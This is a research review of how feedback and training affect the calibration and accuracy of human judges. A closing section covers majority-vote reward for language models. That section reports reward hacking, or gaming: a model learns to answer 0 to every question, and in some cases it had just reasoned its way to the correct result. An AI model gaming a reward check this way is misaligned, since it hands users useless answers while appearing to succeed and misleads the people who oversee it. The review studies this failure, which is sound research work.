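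Teaching people a subject can look like teaching them calibration. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European handwriting from American. The trained group got 71% right, against 51% for the untrained group, and was better calibrated. But people tend to be well calibrated anyway on questions they get right 70% to 80% of the time. The training had made the questions easier, so the same level of confidence matched people's accuracy better.

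Stone and Opel therefore used equal numbers of hard and easy slides, chosen by how well 50 other students had done on them. If training only made the slides easier, students should become less overconfident on the hard slides but underconfident on the easy ones. If it improved calibration, they should become better calibrated on the hard slides without getting worse on the easy ones.

In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

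| Slides | Training | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Calibration graph | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard | Art history lecture | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard | None | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy | Calibration graph | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy | Art history lecture | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
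| Easy | None | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, the graph cut overconfidence by almost half without changing discrimination, while the lecture raised discrimination by about 70% but did not reduce overconfidence. The evidence from the easy slides is less clear because the untrained group also improved on them. Neither the drop in overconfidence after the graph nor the rise in discrimination after the lecture was reliably larger than in the untrained group.

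The students who saw their graphs improved by changing which probabilities they used. After training, the other two groups still used 0% and 100% more than any other answer, and these were generally their worst calibrated answers. The students who saw graphs rarely used 0% or 100% and gave most of their answers between 30% and 70%. At any given probability, though, their answers were only slightly better calibrated than everyone else's. They had learned to avoid the ends of the scale, as the experimenter had advised, and on the easy slides this made them slightly underconfident.

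The lecture unexpectedly made students more overconfident on easy slides, even as they learned more. Their correct answers rose by 7 percentage points, but their average confidence rose by about 14. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so the students reasonably supposed they could now classify almost anything. They had no way to find out how much they had learned. In the handwriting experiment, people had only studied samples and worked out their own rules, so they may have expected less of themselves.

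Two other studies fit this explanation. In one, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. In the other, people who learned their results on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. In both cases people seem to have used the results to judge their ability, and raised or lowered their confidence across all questions.

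Many professions give their students only the equivalent of the lecture. Stone and Opel point out that most medical and clinical psychology programmes teach the signs of illness but offer little guidance on how to turn them into probabilities. Meteorologists, who do get calibration training, are generally much better calibrated.

### Analysts who were already too cautious

The students with graphs became only slightly underconfident, and only on easy slides. Kelly and Mandel (2024) later found a much clearer case of underconfidence in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course. One of the analysts' employers had used the course and asked for an evaluation.

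The course takes three or four hours and includes six calibration tests, each followed by the correct answers and a comparison between the trainee's expected and actual scores. It also teaches two exercises. In the equivalent bet test, trainees imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000: having the right answer, or spinning a wheel whose chance of paying out equals their stated confidence. If they would prefer the wheel, their confidence is too high and they should lower it. In the premortem, they assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it. This is similar to what Koriat and colleagues did when they asked people for a reason that contradicted their answer.

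The researchers' own tests asked about the populations of large cities. The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and gave their confidence in each answer. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true population. The second test used new questions, matched to those in the first for difficulty or familiarity.

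Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the analysts had started with opposite biases on the two tasks, which cancel out in an average.

The analysts were badly overconfident on the range questions. Across the two tests, their 90% ranges contained the true figure only about 56% of the time. Training greatly reduced this bias, by more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident. Their confidence averaged 12 points below their accuracy across the two tests, and the gap was wider after the course than before. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a drop that could be due to chance. Since the gap widened, their confidence must have fallen by more than four points.

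Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident but no better at monitoring their own judgement. Better monitoring should have lowered their confidence where they were overconfident and raised it where they were underconfident, but they became less confident on both tasks. The course would have looked successful if the study had included only range questions, and harmful if it had included only true-or-false questions.

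The researchers also found almost no correlation between analysts' gains on the two tasks (−0.06 for calibration and −0.10 for bias, neither reliably different from zero). They take this as further evidence against a general skill, but it is weaker evidence than the opposite effects on the two tasks. With only 20 questions per test, a person's change in score is mostly noise, which would hide a real correlation. A general loss of confidence should also produce a correlation, because the people who lost the most confidence on one task would probably lose the most on the other.

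The course may explain the direction of the shift. It spent far more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and taught trainees that if they were like most people they would be overconfident, especially at first. For range questions, trainees learned to start with extremely wide ranges and then narrow them. This advice suits the researchers' measure, which counted how many ranges contained the true figure and ignored their width. One participant regularly gave figures well above 10 billion, more than the world's population, for the population of a single city. Leaving that person out did not change the results, but the example shows that analysts can improve their calibration on such questions by giving less useful answers.

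No comparison group took the tests without the course, so some of the change may have come from taking the test a second time, though that seems unlikely to explain so large an effect on the ranges. The finding also comes from only one course and one profession. An earlier analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were underconfident too, especially when they were likely to be held to account. Training that warns against overconfidence could do more good in a group that is overconfident.

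### Feedback without a teacher

In the studies so far, people received instruction along with their numbers. An experimenter explained the graph and gave advice, or a course told people what mistake to expect. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested feedback without an instructor in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence.

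One group received no feedback. Participants in a second group learned after each question whether their answer was right, and after each block of questions what share they had got right. A third group received all this plus a score for each answer and, at the end of each block, a statement of how over- or underconfident they had been. The score was a version of the logarithmic scoring rule made easier to understand.

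Calibration did not improve in either feedback group. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than the others.

These experiments were much larger than the ones that found an effect, so the null result deserves weight. It doesn't overturn the positive results, because the training was different. In the art history experiment, students got a graph of their answers at each probability, a private conversation and specific advice, which nearly all of them could repeat back. Their later answers closely matched the advice. Being told to avoid extreme answers may have had more effect than the graph. None of these experiments gave one group the graph and another group only the advice, so they can't show whether it did.

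A smaller study had more success without an instructor. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app reduced overconfidence modestly and improved both calibration and the Brier score. The training was generic, so its effect seems to have carried over to football.

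Better calibration alone lowers the Brier score, so the students' improved scores don't show that they became better judges of football. The researchers also compared students matched on their characteristics, which gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly formed groups. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

### What tournament training taught

The strongest evidence that a short course can improve judgement comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. A research team called the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to receive training and others to receive none.

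The training took an hour or less, and its effects lasted for months. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported that training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. This is the main exception to the laboratory finding that feedback on calibration leaves discrimination unchanged.

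But calibration feedback was only a small part of the training. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), this part warned trainees about overconfidence and gave them a knowledge test on which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been. The rest taught forecasting methods: asking how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, and using statistical models where available.

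These methods can improve discrimination because they prompt forecasters to look for information. For example, a forecaster predicting whether a prime minister will resign can learn something new about the case by checking how often prime ministers in similar trouble have resigned. In this respect the training was more like the art history lecture than the calibration graph, though it taught people how to find facts rather than giving them the facts.

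There are several reasons to think that the methods mattered more than the calibration feedback. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used when they explained a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that only one, comparison with similar past events, was reliably associated with better scores. Two were associated with worse scores. One of these was reviewing past mistakes, probably because people do that after a bad forecast. The forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this correlation can't show that comparison caused the better scores.

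In the first year, some forecasters took a course on scenarios instead of the one on probability. It taught them to imagine a range of possible futures, question their assumptions and keep their probabilities coherent. Among the forecasters whom Chang and colleagues analysed, the scenario course improved Brier scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the probability course. Mellers and colleagues, whose analysis included people working in groups, found that the probability course did better, but that the scenario course still beat no training. So a course organised around scenarios could produce much of the benefit.

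Training may also have made people work harder. In the first year, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, which accounted for part of their advantage in Chang and colleagues' analysis. The extra forecasts can't account for all of it, because Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit after controlling for how often and how early people forecast.

The untrained forecasters are a test of feedback without a course, because everyone in the tournament could see their own Brier score and rank. If this kind of feedback taught people to forecast, those with several years of experience should have been better than newcomers. Chang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from having taken part in an earlier year. Moore and colleagues found that calibration improved within each tournament year, but forecasters with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with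 one.

Moore and colleagues also separated confidence from accuracy, using nearly half a million forecasts. The hit rate in the table is how often the outcome a forecaster thought most likely actually happened.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
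| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about two points, with roughly two thirds of the drop coming from lower confidence and one third from a higher hit rate. Working in a team also reduced overconfidence, but mainly by making people right more often. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online, and their hit rate rose by about two points while their confidence rose by only one.

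Even so, the analysts' problem did not appear here. The untrained forecasters were slightly overconfident, so they needed to become a little less confident. A course with the same effect would have worsened the calibration of people who were already underconfident.

### Why relabelling is still worth having

The physician who said 100% instead of 80% could have led a patient into a risky treatment. Some tournament forecasts needed a similarly large correction. Forecasters said they were completely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but these came true only 84% of the time.

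Suppose an official receives a forecast that a supply route is certain to stay open. A reserve stock would cost $1 million, and a closure without one would cost $10 million, so the stock is worth buying if the chance of closure is above 10%. An official who takes the forecast at face value has no reason to buy it. But if such forecasts come true only 84% of the time, going without the stock has an expected cost of $1.6 million. A forecast of 84% instead of 100% would justify buying the stock, which saves $600,000 on average.

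With a record of past forecasts, the official could make this correction without the forecaster's help, but such a record often doesn't exist. Kelly and Mandel note that intelligence analysts rarely receive timely or thorough feedback on their performance, and the people who read their reports are unlikely to know more about that performance than the analysts do. Every reader benefits if the analysts correct their own numbers.

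But the correction has to match the error. Suppose another forecaster gives the route a 95% chance of staying open, and this forecaster's 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time. The expected cost of a closure is $500,000, so the official is right not to buy the stock. If a course teaches this forecaster to say 85%, the official will spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Foster and Hart's calibeating procedure avoids this because it corrects each probability by its own record, so it can move a probability up or down. A general warning against overconfidence can't do that, so Kelly and Mandel advise organisations to consider which way their experts err before buying a course.

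## What do people learn from feedback on the consistency or pattern of their answers?

Trainers can also give feedback on the pattern of a person's answers, such as two probabilities that don't sum to 1 or the same high rating for every employee. People quickly learn to correct such patterns. Their answers also become more accurate if the training teaches them how to work out an answer or recognise a good one. If they learn only what a good set of answers looks like, their accuracy may not improve and can fall.

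### A lesson in coherence

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a short lesson. Each problem described a game show in which a mystery person was initially equally likely to belong to Group A or Group B, and the trainees gave the probability of each. In one problem, the mystery person had an attribute shared by 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. If each group has 100 members, 42 people in Group A and 2 in Group B have the attribute, so the probability that the person belongs to Group A is 42 out of 44, or 95%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

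A common mistake is to repeat the figures in the question and answer 42% for Group A and 2% for Group B. Those are the chances that a member of each group has the attribute, not the chances that a person with the attribute belongs to each group. The two answers should sum to 100% but sum to 44%, so the mistake makes them incoherent. Before the lesson, the trainees' two probabilities summed to 91% on average, and to 83% on the problems where this mistake would give a total below 100%.

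The lesson taught trainees to turn percentages into numbers of people and draw them as a tree. Mandel illustrates this with a well-known breast cancer screening problem. One percent of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. So only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8%. In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer roughly ten times too high. Mandel's trainees practised with trees like this one and learned that the probabilities of two alternatives must sum to 1.

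After the lesson, the trainees' probabilities summed to 0.99 on average. Among all but the three trainees who had mostly answered 50%, the share whose probabilities summed to 1 on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. The trainees also had to choose one group for each person. The share who always chose the group they had given the higher probability rose from 53% to 83%, although the lesson had not mentioned choices.

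Their answers also moved closer to the correct ones, which does not follow from the better sums alone. If the correct answers were 95% for Group A and 5% for Group B, a trainee could write 42% and 58%, which sum to 100%, and be wrong by 53 percentage points on both. Coherent projection would change 42% and 2% to 70% and 30%, still 25 points from the correct answers. The trainees' totals rose on the problems where they had been too low and hardly changed on the others, so the trainees had not simply learned to write larger numbers.

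Coherence and accuracy are hard to separate on problems like these, because the question supplies all the facts and the rules of probability determine the answer. Trainees who learn the rules do gain knowledge, but only of how to combine facts. An analyst who applies the rules correctly to a wrong estimate of how common an attribute is will still get a wrong answer. Mandel did not test the trainees on real events, and notes that intelligence analysts seldom have exact probabilities for their evidence.

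The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't test whether the benefit lasts, but Mandel cites experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that suggest it can. In those experiments, people who learned with trees or similar diagrams did as well five weeks to three months later as they had at first, while people who learned the formula mostly got worse. Mandel's trainees gave their two probabilities one after the other, which makes it easy to notice that they should sum to 1. People are less coherent when unrelated questions come in between.

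### Three ways to fix the same inconsistency

Mandel's trainees never received a score for the coherence of their own answers, but people who use the Analytic Hierarchy Process do. Thomas Saaty devised this method for ranking options by comparing them in pairs. Suppose a committee choosing among three sites for a clinic judges site A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A and C equally good. The first two comparisons imply that A is six times as good as C, so the third is inconsistent with them.

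The method measures the misfit with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent comparisons and averages 1 for random ones. Saaty's rule of thumb is to reconsider the comparisons if the ratio is above 0.1, and the committee's is about 0.3. The committee can reduce the ratio to 0 by changing any one of its three comparisons.

| Comparison the committee changes | Share of the total score for A, B and C | Best site |
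|---|---|---|
| A is six times as good as C | 60%, 30%, 10% | A |
| B is three times as good as A | 20%, 60%, 20% | B |
| C is twice as good as B | 40%, 20%, 40% | A and C tie |

A high ratio can help the committee find a mistake, such as a comparison entered the wrong way round. It may also lead members to reconsider the sites. But they can get a perfect ratio without reconsidering them, and the ratio gives no reason to prefer any of the three repairs over the others.

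A lower ratio is therefore not evidence of a better ranking. Researchers could test whether such feedback improves judgement by asking people to compare known quantities, such as the areas of three countries, and checking whether their revised answers are closer to the truth. They can't do this with a committee's preferences, because there is no outside measurement of how much better one site is than another.

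### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

Coherence might still indicate which uncoached assessors know the subject, though early studies did not find this. Wright and colleagues report that in their 1988 and 1994 experiments, people with more coherent probabilities were no better calibrated. In the 1988 experiment, they also used people's probabilities for simple events to calculate the probabilities of combined events. The calculated forecasts followed the rules of probability but were no better calibrated than the forecasts people gave directly. Combining biased probabilities can make the bias worse.

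Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that these experiments were too small to detect a link. They also object that the experiments measured incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out. For example, someone whose probabilities summed to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would look coherent on average.

Collins and colleagues looked for a link by giving coherent people more influence over a group's answer. They reanalysed an experiment by Karvetski and colleagues in which 58 students judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two.

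Suppose a student answers 80%, 30% and 80%. The nearest coherent answers are 70%, 20% and 90%. Each has moved by 0.1, so the distance between the two sets is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.17. One formula for turning this distance into a weight is

weight = e^(−β × distance)

where a larger β penalizes incoherence more heavily. With β set to 10, this student would have about 18% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

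The researchers replaced each person's answers with the nearest coherent set before comparing weighted and unweighted averages, so any remaining gain came from the weights. Across many combinations of formulas and group sizes, weighting reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the group's probabilities and the truth, by at most 21.4%. That result came from simulated groups of 100, which the researchers made by drawing repeatedly from about 30 students, so it may not hold for 100 different people.

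Weighting helped more when related questions were far apart. Some students answered a question on every other topic before they returned to the moon landing, while others answered all the moon questions together. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100%, 0% and 100% in either arrangement, which is coherent without any effort. A student who is guessing may well forget an earlier answer and contradict it if the questions are far apart, but can see how they are related and make the answers coherent if they are together.

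A student's coherence on other topics was much less useful. When the researchers weighted students' answers on each topic by their coherence on the other 59, the gains were small, and close to zero when related questions were grouped together. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Coherence seems better at identifying people who know a particular answer than at identifying good judges in general.

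The results differ when one skill is enough to answer every question. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from figures given in the question. As in Mandel's game show, anyone who could apply Bayes' theorem would be both coherent and accurate. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%, and coherence on one type of question gave some indication of accuracy on another.

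Four participants in the turtle experiments satisfied the coherence rules by accident, by answering 50% every time. The strictest weighting gave them full weight, which made some of the largest groups slightly less accurate than medium-sized ones. People who are confident but wrong also pass the coherence check. A student who is sure that Aldrin was first will say 0%, 100% and 100%, which is as coherent as the right answer.

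A better choice of rule can catch some of these cases. Saying 50% for a statement and 50% for its opposite is coherent, and Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left out the rule that the two must add up to 100%. But saying 50% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 50% for one or the other breaks the addition rule. With β at 10, a student who did this would get only about 6% of full weight.

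Assessors who knew about the weights could easily get around the addition rule too. They could say 30%, 30% and 60% on every topic, or keep notes so that their later answers matched their earlier ones. They would gain influence without knowing more about the moon landing, and coherence would become a poorer guide to who the experts were. This is inferred from the effect of spacing the questions, not from an experiment in which people knew about the weights.

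### How much projection and averaging contribute

Organisations can also repair incoherent answers after people have given them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tried this with answers from 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a detained person from a fictional region with four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 features (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these features the person had. They then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe.

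Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 1. The sum averaged 1.77 among the half of the analysts who had just learned a technique for weighing evidence, and 1.54 among the rest. The researchers corrected each analyst's answers with coherent projection, which would change 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. They then averaged the corrected answers across analysts.

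The table shows the mean absolute error at each stage. The 25% row can be calculated from the correct probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| Answers | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers after projection | 0.21 |
| Individual analysts | 0.23 |
| Individual analysts after projection | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Average of all 50 analysts after projection | 0.09 |

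Projection and averaging together reduced the analysts' error by 61%. Projection reduced it by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging then reduced it to 0.09.

Projection reduced the error of random numbers by about the same proportion, so the gain doesn't show that the analysts knew anything about the tribes. Their probabilities were too high overall, and projection fixed that by subtracting the same amount from each. This normally leaves the tribes in the same order, so it can't help an analyst who has picked the wrong tribe. Even after projection, the average analyst did worse than they would have done by answering 25% for every tribe.

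Averaging also reduces the error of random numbers, because high and low answers cancel out, but it did more for the analysts. As Mandel and colleagues averaged more analysts together, the order of the four tribes came closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with random numbers. The average of all 50 analysts was also clearly more accurate than assigning 25% to every tribe, which is what averages of random numbers tend towards. Each analyst seems to have known a little, but when the researchers shuffled each analyst's own numbers among the tribes, the error rose by only about 0.03.

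Giving more weight to coherent analysts did slightly worse than a plain average. One possible reason is that all the questions about the tribes were on the same page, an arrangement that made coherence less informative in the student experiment.

Half of the analysts had learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. These analysts were much better at recognising useful evidence. Their ratings of its usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But their probabilities were no more accurate. Their error was 0.26 and the others' was 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. After projection, the two groups did about equally well.

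All these errors are measured from an answer calculated by assuming that the features are independent within each tribe. The study can't show how much projection and averaging would improve forecasts of real events.

### Sensible prices from an arbitrary number

People can also give orderly answers that start from a meaningless number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness" in a 2003 paper. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay.

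Students with higher numbers offered much more. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines, so checking only whether each student ranked the products sensibly would have revealed almost no problems.

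Later experiments found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that random numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated a related experiment, on how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. So it is unclear how often arbitrary numbers shift prices as much as they did for the keyboard. When they do, feedback on the order of the prices can't correct the shift, because a student could double every price and keep the same order.

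### Training raters to avoid errors

Employers and examination boards also check ratings for suspicious patterns. Psychologists call it halo when a rater scores someone too similarly on different qualities, and leniency when the ratings are too generous. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes courses from the 1940s onwards in which trainers explained these errors and told raters to avoid them. The courses reduced halo and leniency, and the effects of one three-day workshop lasted six months.

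Researchers assumed that the ratings had also become more accurate, but according to Stamoulis, only three published studies had checked this before 1981. In one, *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979), 123 students rated videotapes of actors doing a job. The scripts set how well each actor performed, which gave Borman a standard for judging the ratings. Training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. An earlier study by Borman had a similar result, and in the third, by Bernardin and Pence in 1980, accuracy fell.

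Stamoulis attributes the fall to raters learning to give lower and more varied ratings after hearing that high and similar ones are errors. But some employees really are good at everything. Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 for planning, communication and reliability, and a rater would have given those scores before the course. After it, the rater gives 6, 4 and 3. The ratings now show less halo and leniency, but two of the three are wrong. The purpose of the course was obvious, so raters may also have been trying to please the trainers.

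Stamoulis tested part of this explanation. If error training gives people a bad habit, it should do the most harm to raters who already have sound standards. Stamoulis did not find this in the accuracy results, but found some support for it in the reliability results. The new habit is therefore a plausible but not established explanation of Bernardin and Pence's result.

Correcting a rater's scores afterwards carries a similar risk. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, gives the example of a rater who marks essays too severely. If an examination board raises all of the rater's marks, it will also raise any that were already right. Raczynski calls patterns such as halo and severity indirect evidence of quality, because researchers find them by comparing raters with one another rather than with an expert.

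Later research has offered little support for error training. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, concluded from earlier studies that it had virtually no effect on accuracy. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, compared several courses in studies of 85 students and 42 employees. People who took the course on errors learned more about rating biases. But people who took a course combining error training with three other kinds gave the job performance ratings closest to those of experts.

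### Teaching raters what good work looks like

Frame-of-reference training has a better record. Trainers explain what good, average and poor work look like. Raters practise on examples, then learn the correct rating for each one and the reasons for it. Like the art history lecture, this training teaches people about the subject they are judging.

In 1994, Woehr and Huffcutt combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found a benefit, though its size varied across measures of accuracy. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give the later estimate as 0.50, which is still a sizeable gain.

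Raters need to learn different things for different rating forms. Pulakos had 144 students rate videotapes of managers talking to a problem employee. One form was for rating how effective the manager was, and the other for rating how often the manager did certain things. Some students took a course on what counts as effective. Others took a course in which they memorised the list of behaviours and practised counting them. Both courses made ratings of effectiveness more accurate, though the course on effectiveness helped more. Only the counting course made ratings of frequency more accurate.

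Essay markers may not need group discussion to benefit from frame-of-reference training. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 markers to train either in a group or at their own pace, and the two methods were about equally effective. Markers may therefore learn mainly from the scored examples and the explanations that come with them.

In all these studies, an accurate rating is one that matches experts' judgement. If the experts share a mistake, raters will learn it and appear more accurate as a result. Training can therefore bring raters closer to an organisation's standard even if that standard is poor.

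Many examiners receive training that nobody has tested, even against experts. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026), a review of research on medical examiners, found seven studies of general training courses. Short, structured training was associated with more accurate scoring, but evaluation across the seven studies was minimal or covered only participants' opinions of the course.

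### When the performance data are false

Examiners who set pass marks often receive a different kind of feedback. For each question, they estimate how many barely qualified candidates would answer it correctly. They then see how real candidates did and may change their estimates. The results show them which questions are harder than they look, but also give them numbers they can copy.

In 2009, Clauser and colleagues tested how physicians used such data when setting a pass mark for a medical licensing examination. They falsified the data for some of the questions. The physicians changed their estimates to fit the data they saw, even where it was false.

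If all the figures had been real, the revised estimates would have looked better informed. The false figures show that the physicians largely followed the data instead of using it to check their own judgement. Following the data can be reasonable, since people find it hard to estimate how difficult a question is and an examination board's data are normally correct. But if physicians do this, agreement between their revised estimates and the data is not independent evidence that the pass mark is right.

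Mee and colleagues later repeated the experiment but warned the judges that some of the figures were wrong, without saying which. These judges relied on the data less than judges in the earlier studies, but how much they changed their judgments still depended little on whether a figure was true. Kelly and Mandel's analysts had reacted similarly to warnings about overconfidence, lowering their confidence even on questions where it was already too low.

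## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A language model trained with majority-vote reward is rewarded for giving the most common of its own answers. It has only those answers to learn from, whereas the physicians who set pass marks could compare their estimates with examination data, even if some of the data were false. The model mostly learns to give on its first try the answer it would have reached by a vote. It can improve beyond that when it trains on many different questions at once, but some models end up giving the same meaningless answer to every question.

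Developers want to reward models for agreeing with themselves because they often have no correct answers to train on. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that as a reward relies less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and more vulnerable to errors that many answers share.

### How majority-vote reward works

The best-known form is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which can train a model on the very questions of a test without using their answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, follow the same method:

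1. Sample 16 responses to one question. Sampling involves chance, so the final answers can differ.
2. Take the commonest final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matches the label, and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become likelier and the others less likely.
5. Do the same for other questions, and repeat with fresh responses from the updated model.

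Suppose that of eight responses, four are 12, three are 15 and one is 20. The average reward is 0.5, so the update makes 12 more likely and the other two answers less likely, even if the right answer is 15. The next group will probably contain more 12s. Once all the responses are 12, every reward equals the average, and the question stops contributing to training.

### A two-question example

Suppose a model answers two questions many times. On the first, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers 25% of the time. On the second, its most common answer is the right one, which it gives 50% of the time. Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself drives it toward its most common answer to each question, which is wrong for the first and right for the second.

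| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to question 1 | 35% | 0% |
| Right answers to question 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 42.5% | 50% |
| Average share of responses that match the majority | 45% | 100% |

Accuracy has risen by 7.5 points, but the model has gained no new knowledge. A vote over its original responses would also have got one question out of two right. Someone who asks each question only once still benefits, because a single response now gives the answer that previously required a vote.

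Training made the model worse on the first question, which it now always gets wrong. Before training, a set of ten responses would have included the right answer almost 99% of the time, so anyone able to check answers could have found it. The responses also disagreed with each other, which was a warning that the model was unsure. After training, they all agree on the wrong answer, just as they do when the model is right.

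*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general result in a proposition called "Model Collapse". If training keeps maximizing the majority-vote reward on a question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model still ends up earning full reward. The proposition treats one question at a time, so it leaves out how training on one question affects the others.

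Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, produced something close to the two-question example with a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 128 competition maths problems chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The share of correct single responses rose from 35% to 48%, but the accuracy of the majority vote did not rise.

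### When every question gets the same answer

A model can reach perfect agreement on answers other than the ones it originally gave most often. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a certain strength. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula before again answering 0. All its responses agreed, so each earned the full reward.

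The model improved at first and collapsed only after about 500 training steps. It is very unlikely to have started with 0 as its most common answer to the sucrose question, so the two-question example doesn't explain the result. Answering 0 earns the reward because it makes the responses agree whatever the question is. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, the model could ignore its own correct reasoning without losing any reward. This is a very clear case of gaming, because the answers pass the check perfectly but are useless.

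Hwang and Hwang saw a milder version when they trained a small model to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Its answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter.

In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths beforehand, improved on both maths and science. The models without that extra training failed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths even as its training reward went up.

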